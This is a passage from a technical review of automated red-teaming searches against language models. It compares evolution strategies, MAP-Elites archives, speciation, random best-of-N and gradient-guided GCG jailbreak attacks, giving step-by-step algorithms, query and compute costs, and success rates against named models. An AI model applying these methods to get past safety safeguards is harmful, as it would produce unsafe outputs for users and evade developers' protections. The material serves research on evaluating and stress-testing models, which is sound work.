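CMA-ES has a single mean, so it cannot stay centred on two regions at once. Suppose failing prompts lie around −5 and 5 along one direction of the encoding, with harmless prompts in between, and the search starts at 0. If three of the six equally weighted parents come from each side, their average is 0. The samples spread towards both regions, but their mean stays among harmless prompts. If four parents come from the right, the mean moves to about 1.7, and more of the next generation lands on that side. The imbalance tends to grow until the samples surround one region, and the step size then usually shrinks.

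A population that does not average its parents can keep two kinds of failure for longer, but chance eventually removes one. If six parents produce 12 offspring per generation, each offspring copies the kind of a randomly chosen parent, and all of them score equally well, then a population that starts with three parents of each kind loses one kind after about seven generations on average, or 86 evaluations. A difference in score usually speeds this up.

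### Restarts

The simplest remedy is to run the search again from a new starting point. Suppose a run ends in failure A with probability 0.9 and in failure B with probability 0.1. Ten independent runs all miss B with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so they find it with probability 65%. Reaching 90% takes

n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9,

which means 22 runs. With a total of 2,000 queries, each run gets about 90, or seven generations of 12. That may be too short to reach either failure.

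In 2005 Auger and Hansen proposed restarting CMA-ES with a larger population each time. Larger populations are less likely to stop at a minor local optimum, but the number of queries grows quickly. If the population starts at 12 and doubles at each restart, and every run lasts 30 generations, the first two runs use 1,080 queries in total and the third uses another 1,440.

Using more parents can also make the less common failure, B, harder to find. If each parent in the first generation has a 30% chance of lying near B, and the run ends wherever most of those parents lie, then 16% of runs with five parents end in B, compared with fewer than 2% of runs with 25. To have a 90% chance of finding B, the tester would need 13 runs with five parents or about 130 runs with 25.

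Where the search restarts also affects how many distinct failures it finds. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) reports that modern CMA-ES programs restart from the best solution found so far. This suits a search for a single optimum. A tester looking for new kinds of failure should restart elsewhere, since the best solution so far probably belongs to a kind already found.

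### Species

Restarts keep different kinds of failure apart by running separate searches, while niching methods do so within one population. Fitness sharing, one of the oldest niching methods, divides each candidate's score by the number of similar candidates, counting itself. If nine prompts of kind A each score 0.9 and one of kind B scores 0.6, each A prompt's score falls to 0.1 while B's remains 0.6. Speciation goes further by restricting which prompts compete or reproduce with each other.

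The search that Shelar and Desell ran on Llama 3.1 8B works as follows under the leader rule:

1. Score the new prompts and process them from best to worst.
2. Find the nearest species leader or ungrouped prompt. If it is within 0.10, the new prompt joins that species or forms a new one with the ungrouped prompt. Otherwise it stays ungrouped.
3. Merge established species whose leaders are within 0.10 of each other.
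4. Retire members that are now too far from their leader, and keep at most the 25 best in each species.
5. Choose parents, normally two from one random species. If the average score stops rising, take three from the best species instead. If the average is rising but the best score has stalled, take one from each of three random species.
6. Stop using a species once it has supplied parents seven times in a row without improving.

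The normal mode picks a species before it picks parents, so a species with two members is as likely to be picked as one with 25. The chain rule replaces the second and third steps with links between neighbouring prompts, and it retires no members.

They tested each rule with each distance, and also tested their earlier search, ToxSearch, which has no species. Each of the five searches ran ten times with the same starting prompts and budget. Fitness was the moderation tool's score for illicit content. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

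| Search | Average fitness of the 50 best prompts | Species at the end | Largest species' share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader rule | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embeddings, chain rule | 0.80 | 55 | 21% |
| Entailment, leader rule | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Entailment, chain rule | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| No species | 0.60 | – | – |

The search with two species scored as well as the one with 55, so more species did not mean better prompts. The chain rule's apparent advantage is also uncertain, because its 95% interval included zero with both embeddings (−0.11 to 0.22) and entailment (−0.004 to 0.32). Those intervals compare the two rules with each other, so they don't show whether using species reliably beats searching without them.

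Species did not preserve variety among the best prompts either. The average distance between the top 50 prompts fell during the search in every version, and neither rule consistently slowed the decline. The versions differed most clearly in the topics of prompts that scored above 0.9. Under the chain rule, 21 species reached that level with embeddings and covered 20 of the starting topics. With entailment, 70 ungrouped prompts reached it but covered only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts were related to a single starting prompt.

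The 21 species probably come from all ten runs combined, since the median run had only three species with a member scoring at least 0.8. If so, each run contributed about two on average, and much of the variety came from repeating the search. The topics describe where the prompts came from, not what the target model did wrong.

### Archives

An archive keeps different kinds by storing them separately. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes quality-diversity methods as searches for a collection of solutions that are good individually and varied as a group. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, divides a few chosen features into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell, called its elite. It starts with random candidates and then repeats four steps:

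1. Pick a random elite.
2. Mutate it.
3. Measure the offspring's fitness and features, which determine its cell.
4. Store the offspring if the cell is empty or if it beats the elite there.

An offspring that scores 0.2 in an empty cell survives even if another cell holds a prompt that scores 0.9, so high-scoring prompts cannot crowd out other kinds that fall into different cells. Prompts in the same cell still compete, so if the grid puts two kinds of failure in one cell, the archive keeps only one of them.

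Noise weakens the guarantee that an elite is the best prompt in its cell. If every prompt in a cell fails 10% of the time and the search tests 20 of them once each with a yes/no judge, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. One failure proves that this kind of failure exists, but the elite is just the first prompt that happened to fail, and later prompts can at best tie with it. Dong and colleagues point to versions of quality-diversity search that are designed for uncertain scores and can make archives more reliable.

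### CMA-ES with an archive

Standard MAP-Elites mutates numerical candidates with a fixed step size. Fontaine and colleagues' method, CMA-ME, replaces these mutations with several small CMA-ES searches, called emitters, that share one archive. Each emitter has its own mean, covariance matrix and step size, and the emitters take turns producing candidates.

The main change is how an emitter ranks its offspring. An improvement emitter puts offspring that fill empty cells at the top, ordered by fitness, followed by those that beat an existing elite, ordered by the size of the gain. It ignores the rest. So an offspring that scores 0.2 in an empty cell ranks above one that raises a cell from 0.5 to 0.8, and one that scores 0.9 in a cell whose elite scores 0.95 has no influence. The emitter updates its mean, covariance and step size from this ranking. If no offspring improved the archive, it restarts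 from a random elite.

The team also tested two other kinds of emitter. An optimising emitter ranks offspring by fitness, as CMA-ES does, but restarts from a random elite. A random-direction emitter picks a direction across the grid and ranks offspring by how far they move that way. The table shows the share of cells filled on the sphere function and in Hearthstone, an online card game. In the Hearthstone tests, each candidate was a small neural network that chose moves.

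| Method | Sphere, 20 coordinates | Sphere, 100 coordinates | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 14% | 7% | 16% |
| MAP-Elites, fixed step size | 40% | 16% | 21% |
| CMA-ME, optimising | 10% | 3% | not tested |
| CMA-ME, random direction | 61% | 28% | not tested |
| CMA-ME, improvement | 60% | 21% | 29% |

On the sphere, the comparison was fair to MAP-Elites because Fontaine and colleagues tried 101 fixed step sizes and used the one with the best coverage. In the card game, they tried only three and the smallest did best, so an even smaller one might have narrowed the gap.

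All three emitters adapt in much the same way, yet their coverage with 20 coordinates ranged from 10% to 61%. Adaptation narrowed the search when selection rewarded fitness and widened it when selection rewarded new cells. In the card game, the best player from the wider search won 64% of its games, compared with 43% for CMA-ES and 49% for MAP-Elites.

An improvement emitter is also useful when failures are rare. If every prompt scores zero, CMA-ES cannot rank them, but an improvement emitter can still rank prompts by whether they filled new cells and adapt its steps accordingly. This moves the search systematically across a plateau of harmless prompts. It helps only if the features are related to failures, and the signal disappears once the reachable cells are full.

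The budgets were far larger than those of most language model tests. Each run of the card game evaluated 50,000 candidates, with 200 games per candidate, on a grid of 10,000 cells. A tester with 2,000 queries could fill at most a fifth of that grid, but would have an average of 20 queries per cell on a grid of 100 cells.

### Archives of attack prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced MAP-Elites to the red teaming of language models. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, such as a type of risk combined with a style of attack. Another model compares the target's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the archive keeps the more effective prompt. A single run can produce hundreds of adversarial prompts. The tester must define the features in advance, and the size of the grid limits how many prompts the archive can hold.

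*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the second limit by letting each cell hold many prompts. In each round, the search picks a stored prompt and a random cell, and asks a model for 20 rewrites that fit the cell. It filters out rewrites that are too similar to the original, sends the rest to the target model, and stores every prompt whose answer a safety classifier rates at least 60% likely to be unsafe.

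After 1,000 rounds against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus's archive held 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Most of this difference arises because Rainbow Teaming keeps only one prompt per cell and discards the others, even if they also cause failures. The two methods also probably used different numbers of queries over the same number of rounds, since RainbowPlus could send up to 20 prompts per round.

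A variant that reported only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell removes the difference in storage. For one set of starting prompts, 89% of the variant's prompts produced unsafe answers from Gemma 2 9B, compared with 3% for Rainbow Teaming. Picking the best of many candidates per cell would account for some of this gain in prompt quality. The classifier that guided the search was also a smaller version of the one that judged the results, so the two may share errors.

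RainbowPlus's coverage is harder to assess. Its diversity score of about 0.84 measures how few words the prompts share, so rewording a single attack can raise it. The published algorithm also files each prompt under the cell the rewriting model was asked to target, without checking that the prompt fits. And because it chooses cells at random, every cell gets about the same number of attempts regardless of earlier results. Comparing RainbowPlus with a model that writes new prompts for each cell, without stored parents, would show how much of the coverage comes from evolution.

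Mitra used the original rule of one elite per cell, with 30 prompts in each of 30 generations. Coverage stopped growing around generation 20. The search scored answers coarsely, based on stock refusal phrases, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best answers never scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous reply. Mitra notes that this left the search with no rising scores to follow. It could still spread prompts across the archive's cells but could not improve them.

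The space in that experiment was small enough to search without evolution. Six strategies and six encodings make 36 combinations, so the 900 queries could have tested each one 25 times. An archive is more useful when the tester cannot list the combinations in advance, but then a grid is also less likely to have a cell for every kind of failure.

### Separating the step size from the archive

None of these text experiments shows how self-adapted step sizes affect coverage. RainbowPlus, Mitra's search and the species experiment all keep their mutation operators fixed, so they provide evidence only about archives and species. CMA-ME differs from MAP-Elites in its ranking, covariance matrix, step size and restarts, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

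The cleanest test comes from robotics. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) compared several kinds of mutation in MAP-Elites, using the same archive of 10,000 cells. One version used a fixed step size of 0.1. In another, each elite carried its own step size, which started at 0.1 and adapted by the log-normal rule.

| Task | Coordinates | Evaluations per run | Effect of self-adaptation on cells filled |
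|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test function | 100 | 100,000 | None, as all mutations filled the archive at the same rate |
| Poses of a robot arm | 12 | 100,000 | Faster filling |
| Gaits of a six-legged robot | 36 | 500,000 | No significant effect |

Self-adaptation did not narrow coverage in any of the three tasks, and it helped in one. A plausible reason is that the archive changes which step sizes survive. While many cells are empty, a candidate produced by a long step survives if it lands in a new cell, even with a poor score. Once most cells are full, a candidate has to beat an existing elite, which favours shorter steps. Without an archive, the search normally discards a worse candidate produced by a long step, along with its step size.

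The direction of the mutations had a larger effect than their size. Vassiliades and Mouret also tried moving each elite partly towards or away from another random elite, with longer moves when the two were further apart. On the six-legged robot, this filled 7,274 cells, compared with about 6,700 for both the fixed and the self-adapted step size. Scaling the step size by the same distance without using the direction did not give this gain. *Self-Referential Quality Diversity Through Differential Map-Elites* (2021) similarly uses the differences between stored candidates to set both the size and the direction of a step, to avoid tuning a fixed step size for every problem.

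Few studies have controlled the mutation rate in a quality-diversity search. Bossens and Tarapore (2021), in *On the use of feature-maps and parameter control*, knew of only one before theirs. They compared fixed, self-adapted, gradually reduced and learned rates on a simulated robot arm, and those learned by reinforcement learning were among the best. These results may not carry over to prompts, because robot tasks give every candidate an exact, graded score and their features vary smoothly with the coordinates being mutated.

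Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment on a language model. It would compare fixed and self-adapted step sizes, each with and without an archive, using the same encoding, judge and query budget, and would count kinds of failure by a rule chosen beforehand. If one setting finds failure B in 30% of runs and another in 10%, a tester needs about 60 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four settings and 2,000 queries per run, that comes to 480,000 queries.

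## Efficiency against random and gradient-guided search

How many queries a guided search can save over random search depends mainly on whether the score shows any progress before the first failure.

### How a visible score saves queries

Suppose a random prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a failure. Blind sampling then takes 10,000 queries on average. Now suppose that the failure requires four changes to a prompt, that each mutation makes the next change with probability 0.1, and that the score rises every time. A search that keeps each gain needs about 10 queries per change, or 40 in total, although getting all four changes at once still has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Splitting a failure of probability p into k equally likely visible steps reduces the average cost from 1/p to

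k × (1/p)^(1/k).

Two steps would take 200 queries, and eight would take about 25. The table shows what happens to the four-step search when one of its assumptions fails.

| Condition | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Four visible steps, every gain kept | 40 |
| The score rises only once the first two changes are both present | 120 |
| The score rises only once the first three changes are all present | 1,010 |
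| No intermediate score | 10,000 |
| The search loses one earlier gain in 10% of queries | 100 |
| The search loses one earlier gain in 30% of queries | 580 |
| The search loses all its gains whenever a change fails | 11,110 |
| Half of the starting prompts are dead ends, and the search restarts after 60 queries | 114 |
| Nine in ten starting prompts are dead ends, and the search restarts after 60 queries | 670 |

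Most of the search effort goes into the longest stretch without a visible gain. A judge that detects only the last of four steps reduces the effort by a factor of 10, while one that detects every step reduces it by a factor of 250. If the search loses gains it has already made, this reduction can disappear.

Noise in the score further increases the number of queries needed. If the score wrongly rises after one in ten useless changes, the search produces an average of 3.6 false gains by the time it finds four real ones. Retesting every apparent gain five times would bring the total to about 78 queries, if five tests are enough to distinguish real gains from false ones. Without retests, a false gain may block real improvements under plus selection.

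A program that changes one prompt at random and keeps any improvement would also need 40 queries, so none of this requires an evolution strategy. Adapting the mutation size can only change the probability of each step. If a poor mutation size lowered that probability from 0.1 to 0.02, the search would take 200 queries. Adaptation might recover some of the difference, but it would have only four successful mutations to work from.

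### How gradient-guided search chooses tokens

The best-known gradient-guided attack on language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It edits a short string of tokens attached to a request. Its score is a loss that falls as the target model becomes more likely to start its answer with a chosen compliant opening. One step runs as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once, to get the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position i.
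2. For every token b in the vocabulary, estimate how much the loss would change if b replaced the current token a at that position. The estimate is (e_b − e_a)·gᵢ, where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings.
3. Shortlist the tokens with the lowest estimates at each position, and draw a random sample of replacements from the shortlists.
4. Run the model forwards on each sampled replacement, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.

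The second step needs a derivative, but a table lookup has none. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that looking up a token's embedding gives the same result as multiplying the embedding table by a list that has a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. Multiplication does have a derivative, so one backward pass gives a derivative for every token in the vocabulary.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran GCG with 20 editable tokens, a shortlist of 256 replacements per position and 128 trial replacements per step. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million possible single-token replacements. GCG uses the gradient to rank them all, then tests 128 from a shortlist of 5,120. An evolution strategy without gradients has to test a replacement to learn anything about it.

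GCG also benefits from scoring prompts by the likelihood of a compliant opening, because two prompts rarely get the same score. This finer score may explain some of GCG's advantage when it beats a black-box search that uses only text.

Gradient-guided search requires much more access to the model than an evolution strategy does. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for a related attack as the tokenizer, the embedding layer, the forward pass and the gradients with respect to the prompt's embeddings. Someone testing a closed model can run the search on an open model and send the result to the closed one, but it may be much less effective there. Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred GCG's strings to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model, and the strings succeeded on 15% of the test goals.

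Few experiments measure how much the gradient itself helps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) includes a random baseline and finds it much less effective than a search with predicted gradients. However, the baseline uses one random string per prompt, with no search. A better control would run GCG with its 128 trial replacements drawn from the whole vocabulary instead of the gradient-based shortlist.

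### Counting passes, calls and tokens

If a comparison counts only generated answers, a GCG step costs one query, even though it runs the model more than a hundred times. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations instead. A forward pass over L tokens takes about 2NL operations in a model with N parameters. A backward pass usually counts as two forward passes, and they charge three to cover the work of ranking tokens. One GCG step with its test answer then costs

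(128 + 3) × 2NL₁ + 2NL₂ + 2MJ,

where L₁ is the length of the text GCG optimises, L₂ is the length of the answer, M is the number of parameters in the judge and J is the number of tokens it reads.

This example uses a target model and a judge with 8 billion parameters each, and lengths of 100, 250 and 2,000 tokens, which are typical of their experiments. The optimisation in one GCG step takes 210 trillion operations, the answer 4 trillion and the judge 32 trillion. The optimisation alone takes as many operations as 52 answers from the target model. A random attempt takes 36 trillion operations, almost 90% of them for the judge. With the judge included, a GCG step takes as many operations as about seven random attempts.

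The table gives the compute each attack needed to succeed on half the goals in HarmBench. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt in response to the target model's last answer. The random attack tries one of eight known jailbreak techniques, chosen at random, on each attempt.

| Target model | GCG (trillion operations) | PAIR | Random choice of technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
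| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Random choice used the least compute on every model where the study compared all three. However, GCG ran for only ten steps, which is very short. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that a default GCG run uses more than 10,000 times as much compute as generating the single answer at its end.

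The random attack also starts with techniques that people had already found to work, and its compute total leaves out the work of finding them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that, by this kind of accounting, a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no compute.

The ranking also depends on how effort is measured. After ten attempts per goal on the standard Qwen3 4B, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of the goals and random choice on 86%. A tester with a limited number of calls would choose PAIR for that model, while one with limited compute might choose techniques at random.

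He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue for counting calls to the target model. Outsiders can't measure a closed model's compute, and a provider may limit or suspend an account that keeps sending adversarial prompts. They count one call for every answer the target model generates, including refusals, blocked answers, warm-up rounds and each answer in a batch, and they record calls to the attacking model separately. By contrast, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's published budget and also reports the average number of tokens per query. That suits a project meant to reproduce earlier results, but it doesn't show which search does better on the same budget.

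The unit also affects how random search should allocate its samples. If half of a prompt's variants fail 20% of the time and the rest never fail, two samples from one randomly chosen variant both miss 82% of the time, compared with 81% for one sample from each of two randomly chosen variants. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that sampling a new variant each time is never worse than resampling the same one when each answer takes the same compute.

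Generating another answer to the same variant can take less compute than generating one to a new variant, because the model can reuse its processing of the prompt. When the tester counts compute, the best number of answers per variant in the fitted example is about four if reading a new variant takes as much compute as generating one answer, and about nine if it takes four times as much. A random baseline that ignores this saving would look weaker than it should.

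### Random search at equal budgets

He and colleagues compared 11 attacks on five models, with up to 100 calls to the target model for each of HarmBench's 200 text goals. Their random search, best-of-N, makes random character-level changes to the request and doesn't use the answers to guide later changes. The table shows the share of goals on which each method got at least one answer that a safety classifier flagged.

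| Method | How it searches | Average over five models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 81.3% | 54.5% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutates a pool of prompts | 43.7% | 15.0% |
| PAIR | Rewrites after each answer | 60.8% | 78.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Archive of varied prompts | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| TAP | Tree of rewrites | 70.3% | 85.0% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites combined with set formats | 98.7% | 98.5% |

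On average, random changes beat all three methods that evolve a collection of prompts (AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming), but the results depend on the call budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led best-of-N, the random method, by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, while best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. On GPT-4o, several guided methods were still well ahead of random changes after 100 calls.

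Random search may also benefit more from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. This risk grows with the number of answers for every method, and best-of-N used an average of 42.5 calls per goal, compared with 3.9 for ReNeLLM. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a human check in which correcting for false successes moved a similar random method from first place to last.

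He and colleagues also ran a smaller test on newer models, with 20 calls for each of 100 goals and a stricter judge. The test included their own method, ReCode, which combines rewording, random character changes and a structured format.

| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

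Random character changes did far worse here than the guided searches, but ReCode's results weaken this as evidence for guidance. Each ReCode attempt uses one rewrite and one target call, and the published description mentions no feedback from earlier answers, so ReCode seems to be a random search too, with a better source of prompts. It beat TAP, which uses the answers to decide which prompts to develop, by a wide margin on two of the models and narrowly on the third.

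*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) shows that the gain from random search can depend heavily on how the queries are varied. On a defended version of Llama 3.1 8B, 100 random queries that varied a code-based format raised the success rate by 62.3 percentage points over a single query, while 100 with character changes raised it by 3.0. An evolution strategy could therefore appear very good or very poor depending on which random search a tester compares it with. The fairest baseline is a random search that uses the same mutations and starting prompts as the strategy.

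Beyer and colleagues compared optimisation with repeated sampling at equal compute. They ran five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, on four open models, and sampled many answers from the prompts each attack produced along the way. Moving compute from optimisation to sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points, or reached the same success rate with as little as a hundredth of the compute. The baseline for these gains generates only one answer, at the end of the optimisation. They also report that many common optimisation strategies had little effect on how harmful the answers were. In those cases, much of a search's success may come from the number of answers it collects.

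### Two evolution strategies on language models

Sun and Karafili (2026), in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, tested a (2 + 14) strategy. Mutation replaces, deletes or inserts words. The share of words it may change follows a Gaussian distribution, so most offspring change little and a few change a lot. This distribution stays fixed, and candidates don't inherit step sizes, so the search does not self-adapt. The search adds seven new prompts each generation and stops after eight generations.

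Fitness combines a safety classifier's harm score, the similarity between the prompt and the goal, and a small bonus for wording typical of helpful answers. Refusal matching separately determines whether an answer counts as a success. The table shows the share of 574 goals with at least one success.

| Target model | Unmodified goal | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no system prompt | 65.3% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
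| Llama 2 7B, with system prompt | 0.9% | 23.5% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, no system prompt | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, with system prompt | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 7B, with system prompt | 19.9% | 100% | 100% |

The evolution strategy did better than the genetic algorithm on Llama 2, but it used a population of 14 prompts instead of 10. By the paper's description of the query limit, that gives the strategy 112 queries per goal and the genetic algorithm 80. If every query had the same chance of success, 40% more queries would raise the genetic algorithm's success rates from 23.5% to 31.3% and from 82.1% to 91.0%, close to the strategy's actual results. Extra queries would help less than this because goals differ in difficulty, and the new prompts in each generation make the exact totals uncertain. Still, the extra queries could explain most of the strategy's lead.

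The success criterion also makes the rates hard to interpret. Without a system prompt, Llama 2's answers to almost two thirds of the unmodified goals counted as successes, which suggests that many successes were harmless. Li, Fung and colleagues found that refusal matching can also miss harmful answers that contain a word on its list. Sun and Karafili's list includes words such as "illegal" and "unsafe", which a harmful answer could easily contain. Their prompts surround the request with unrelated text, so the target model may talk about something else instead of refusing.

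The starting prompts came from a well-known jailbreak template and reworded versions of it, and the amount of unrelated text varied by target model. On the weaker models, most searches peaked within the first few generations, and Sun and Karafili conclude that the initial prompts were already strong. The main text has no random baseline with the same budget. A suitable one would fill the same templates with fresh unrelated text for up to 112 queries. The search already does something similar when it adds new prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many successes came from them.

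In one longer run, the score did little to guide the search on a hard goal. Over 64 generations on Llama 2, fitness plateaued for long stretches, and the strategy's best score stayed near 0.25, on a scale where values above 1 are rare. A prompt that closely matches the goal can score 0.2 for similarity alone, even if the answer is harmless. Some of the apparent progress may therefore reflect greater similarity between the prompt and the goal, without the answer getting closer to a failure.

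### The comparison with AutoDAN

Sun and Karafili also compared their searches with two versions of AutoDAN, which uses the target model's token probabilities as its score. On Llama 2 with a system prompt, a basic genetic version reached 37.9% and a hierarchical version, which evolves sentences and words separately, reached 61.3%. On Vicuna, all four methods reached at least 98.7%.

Sun and Karafili say they used AdvBench's harmful behaviours for this comparison because AutoDAN needs a target answer for each goal. The main experiment used a different file, AdvBench's harmful strings. Yet their own searches have identical success rates in both comparisons, and the running times match to the second, so they probably reused the results from the main experiment.

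The percentages support this explanation. The behaviours file has 520 goals, and no whole number of successes out of 520 rounds to 30.3%, the evolution strategy's score. AutoDAN's 37.9% is possible with 520 goals but not with 574. If each method tried every goal in its file, the two methods attacked different goals. In that case, the gap between 30.3% and 61.3% can't show how much the token probabilities helped, because the goals may have differed in difficulty.

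### EvoTox and its random baseline

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) compares EvoTox, a (1 + 5) evolution strategy, with random search using the same number of tests. In EvoTox, a second language model rewrites the current prompt in five ways, each aimed at a kind of toxic content, such as insults or racism. The target model answers all five, and Google's Perspective API scores the answers. The best rewrite replaces the current prompt if its score is at least as high. Each run has ten generations, or 50 tests.

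They repeated this 100 times for each combination of target and rewriting model, on targets ranging from Mistral 7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3. The best answer from an EvoTox run was more toxic than the best from a random run in more than 90% of pairings. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists also rated a sample of answers for toxicity from 1 to 5. Answers to the original questions averaged 1.6, and answers to evolved prompts averaged 4.5.

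The random search, however, drew unmodified questions from a dataset, without the rewriting model or the instructions to aim for toxic content. The comparison shows that the whole method works better than sending the dataset questions unchanged, but it doesn't separate the effects of selection and rewriting. To isolate selection, a tester could rewrite 50 dataset questions once each with the same five instructions. As another control, the tester could rewrite questions repeatedly but choose each parent at random.

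Using an uncensored model to rewrite prompts led to significantly more toxic answers than having the target model rewrite them. Giving the rewriting model the parent prompt's score made no significant difference, and adding a history of previous attempts usually made the results worse. Another variant halved every score above 0.35 to push the search away from prompts where it had stalled. It often found the highest single score, but its typical result was no better.

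EvoTox's tests took 22% to 35% longer than random ones, depending on the target model. Random search could run 61 to 67 tests in the time EvoTox needs for 50, but that small difference would not explain EvoTox's lead over random search. EvoTox also scored higher than AutoDAN, but AutoDAN searches for answers that don't refuse, which need not contain toxic language.

Like Sun and Karafili's search, EvoTox has no self-adapted step size. Its five instructions stay the same throughout the run, so its results can at most provide evidence about selection and rewriting.

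### When a language model writes the candidates

Another language model can use errors or refusals to propose better prompts, so the choice of search rule may matter less. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three ordinary tasks, giving each method the same number of candidates. Their random search shows the rewriting model a summary of the best prompt's errors and asks for three revisions at a high sampling temperature. Their genetic algorithm also combines pairs of prompts, while their agent pipeline writes and runs code to diagnose the errors. All three methods run for ten rounds and keep a revision only if it beats the current best.

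| Method | Formula | FiNER | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| Error-informed random search | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 85.5% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| Agent pipeline | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

Each method was best on one task, and the differences were small. The AppWorld test has 168 tasks, so the 1.8-point gap between the genetic algorithm and random search amounts to three tasks. Despite its name, the random search learns from errors and keeps its best prompt. The results suggest that a population and crossover add little to those two features, at least when every prompt gets a graded score from many tasks.

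In an early evolutionary attack, described in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) started from random tokens and used 50,000 to 150,000 queries per run. They wanted one string that would work with many requests, so evaluating each candidate took 50 answers.

By contrast, *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a median of 24 target queries per goal. REPRO uses a 7-billion-parameter model to mutate and combine prompts, and it learns which of 14 strategy families to try next. It reached 100% success on 36 target models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower count isn't due to better search alone, since REPRO looks for a separate prompt for each goal and starts with a library of known attacks.

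REPRO uses the same judge to guide the search, end it and calculate the reported success rate. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of harmless answers, a search that received 24 answers, all harmless, would still have a 71% chance of reporting a success. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this dependence on the judge. They took the baseline results from papers that used other judges and budgets, so they present their figures as a catalogue rather than a ranking.

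An earlier method by Andriushchenko and colleagues supports the staged calculation. It makes random changes to a string of tokens and scores them using the target model's token probabilities. It reached 100% success on several models with up to 10,000 queries per goal. Simple random search can therefore make progress when it has a graded score, although this method also relied on handwritten templates for each model.

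In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent edit the search program itself, which writes the attacks, and keep any edit that raised a combined score for success and variety. They limited what the agent could edit in three 30-cycle runs against GPT-4.1. The table gives the average share of successful attacks from cycle 18 onwards.

| What the agent could change | Successful attacks |
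|---|---|
| Numbers only, such as sampling temperature and the mix of techniques | 46% |
| Numbers and a library of attack templates | 64% |
| The whole program | 79% |

The first run was closest to step-size adaptation because it adjusted how often and how strongly the program applied fixed techniques. It improved at first and then levelled off. New techniques helped more than better settings for the old ones. But there was only one run of each kind, and the cycles had equal time limits, not equal numbers of target calls. The experiment also lacked a version with random edits, so it doesn't show how much the agent's reasoning contributed.

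### A fair test

A fair test must change only one part of the search at a time, so all the black-box searches below would use the same starting prompts, encoding, judge and number of calls to the target model.

| Search | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Fresh prompts from the original source | – |
| Mutations with parents chosen at random | The effect of the mutation operator |
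| The same mutations with parents chosen by score, fixed step size | The effect of selection |
| The same search with self-adapted step sizes | The effect of step-size adaptation |

The tester should choose the best fixed step size in a pilot on separate goals, because a poor setting would make self-adaptation look better than it is. On an open model, the tester could add GCG as a fifth search, reporting compute alongside calls. The tester should also run a version of GCG that selects its trial replacements at random.

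The goals need to be hard enough that failures are rare. A tester could send 1,000 blind queries for each goal and drop the goals that produce a failure. This would remove almost every goal with a failure probability of 1 in 100 per query and keep about 90% of those with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It would also keep goals that never produce a failure, so the test needs to start with many goals.

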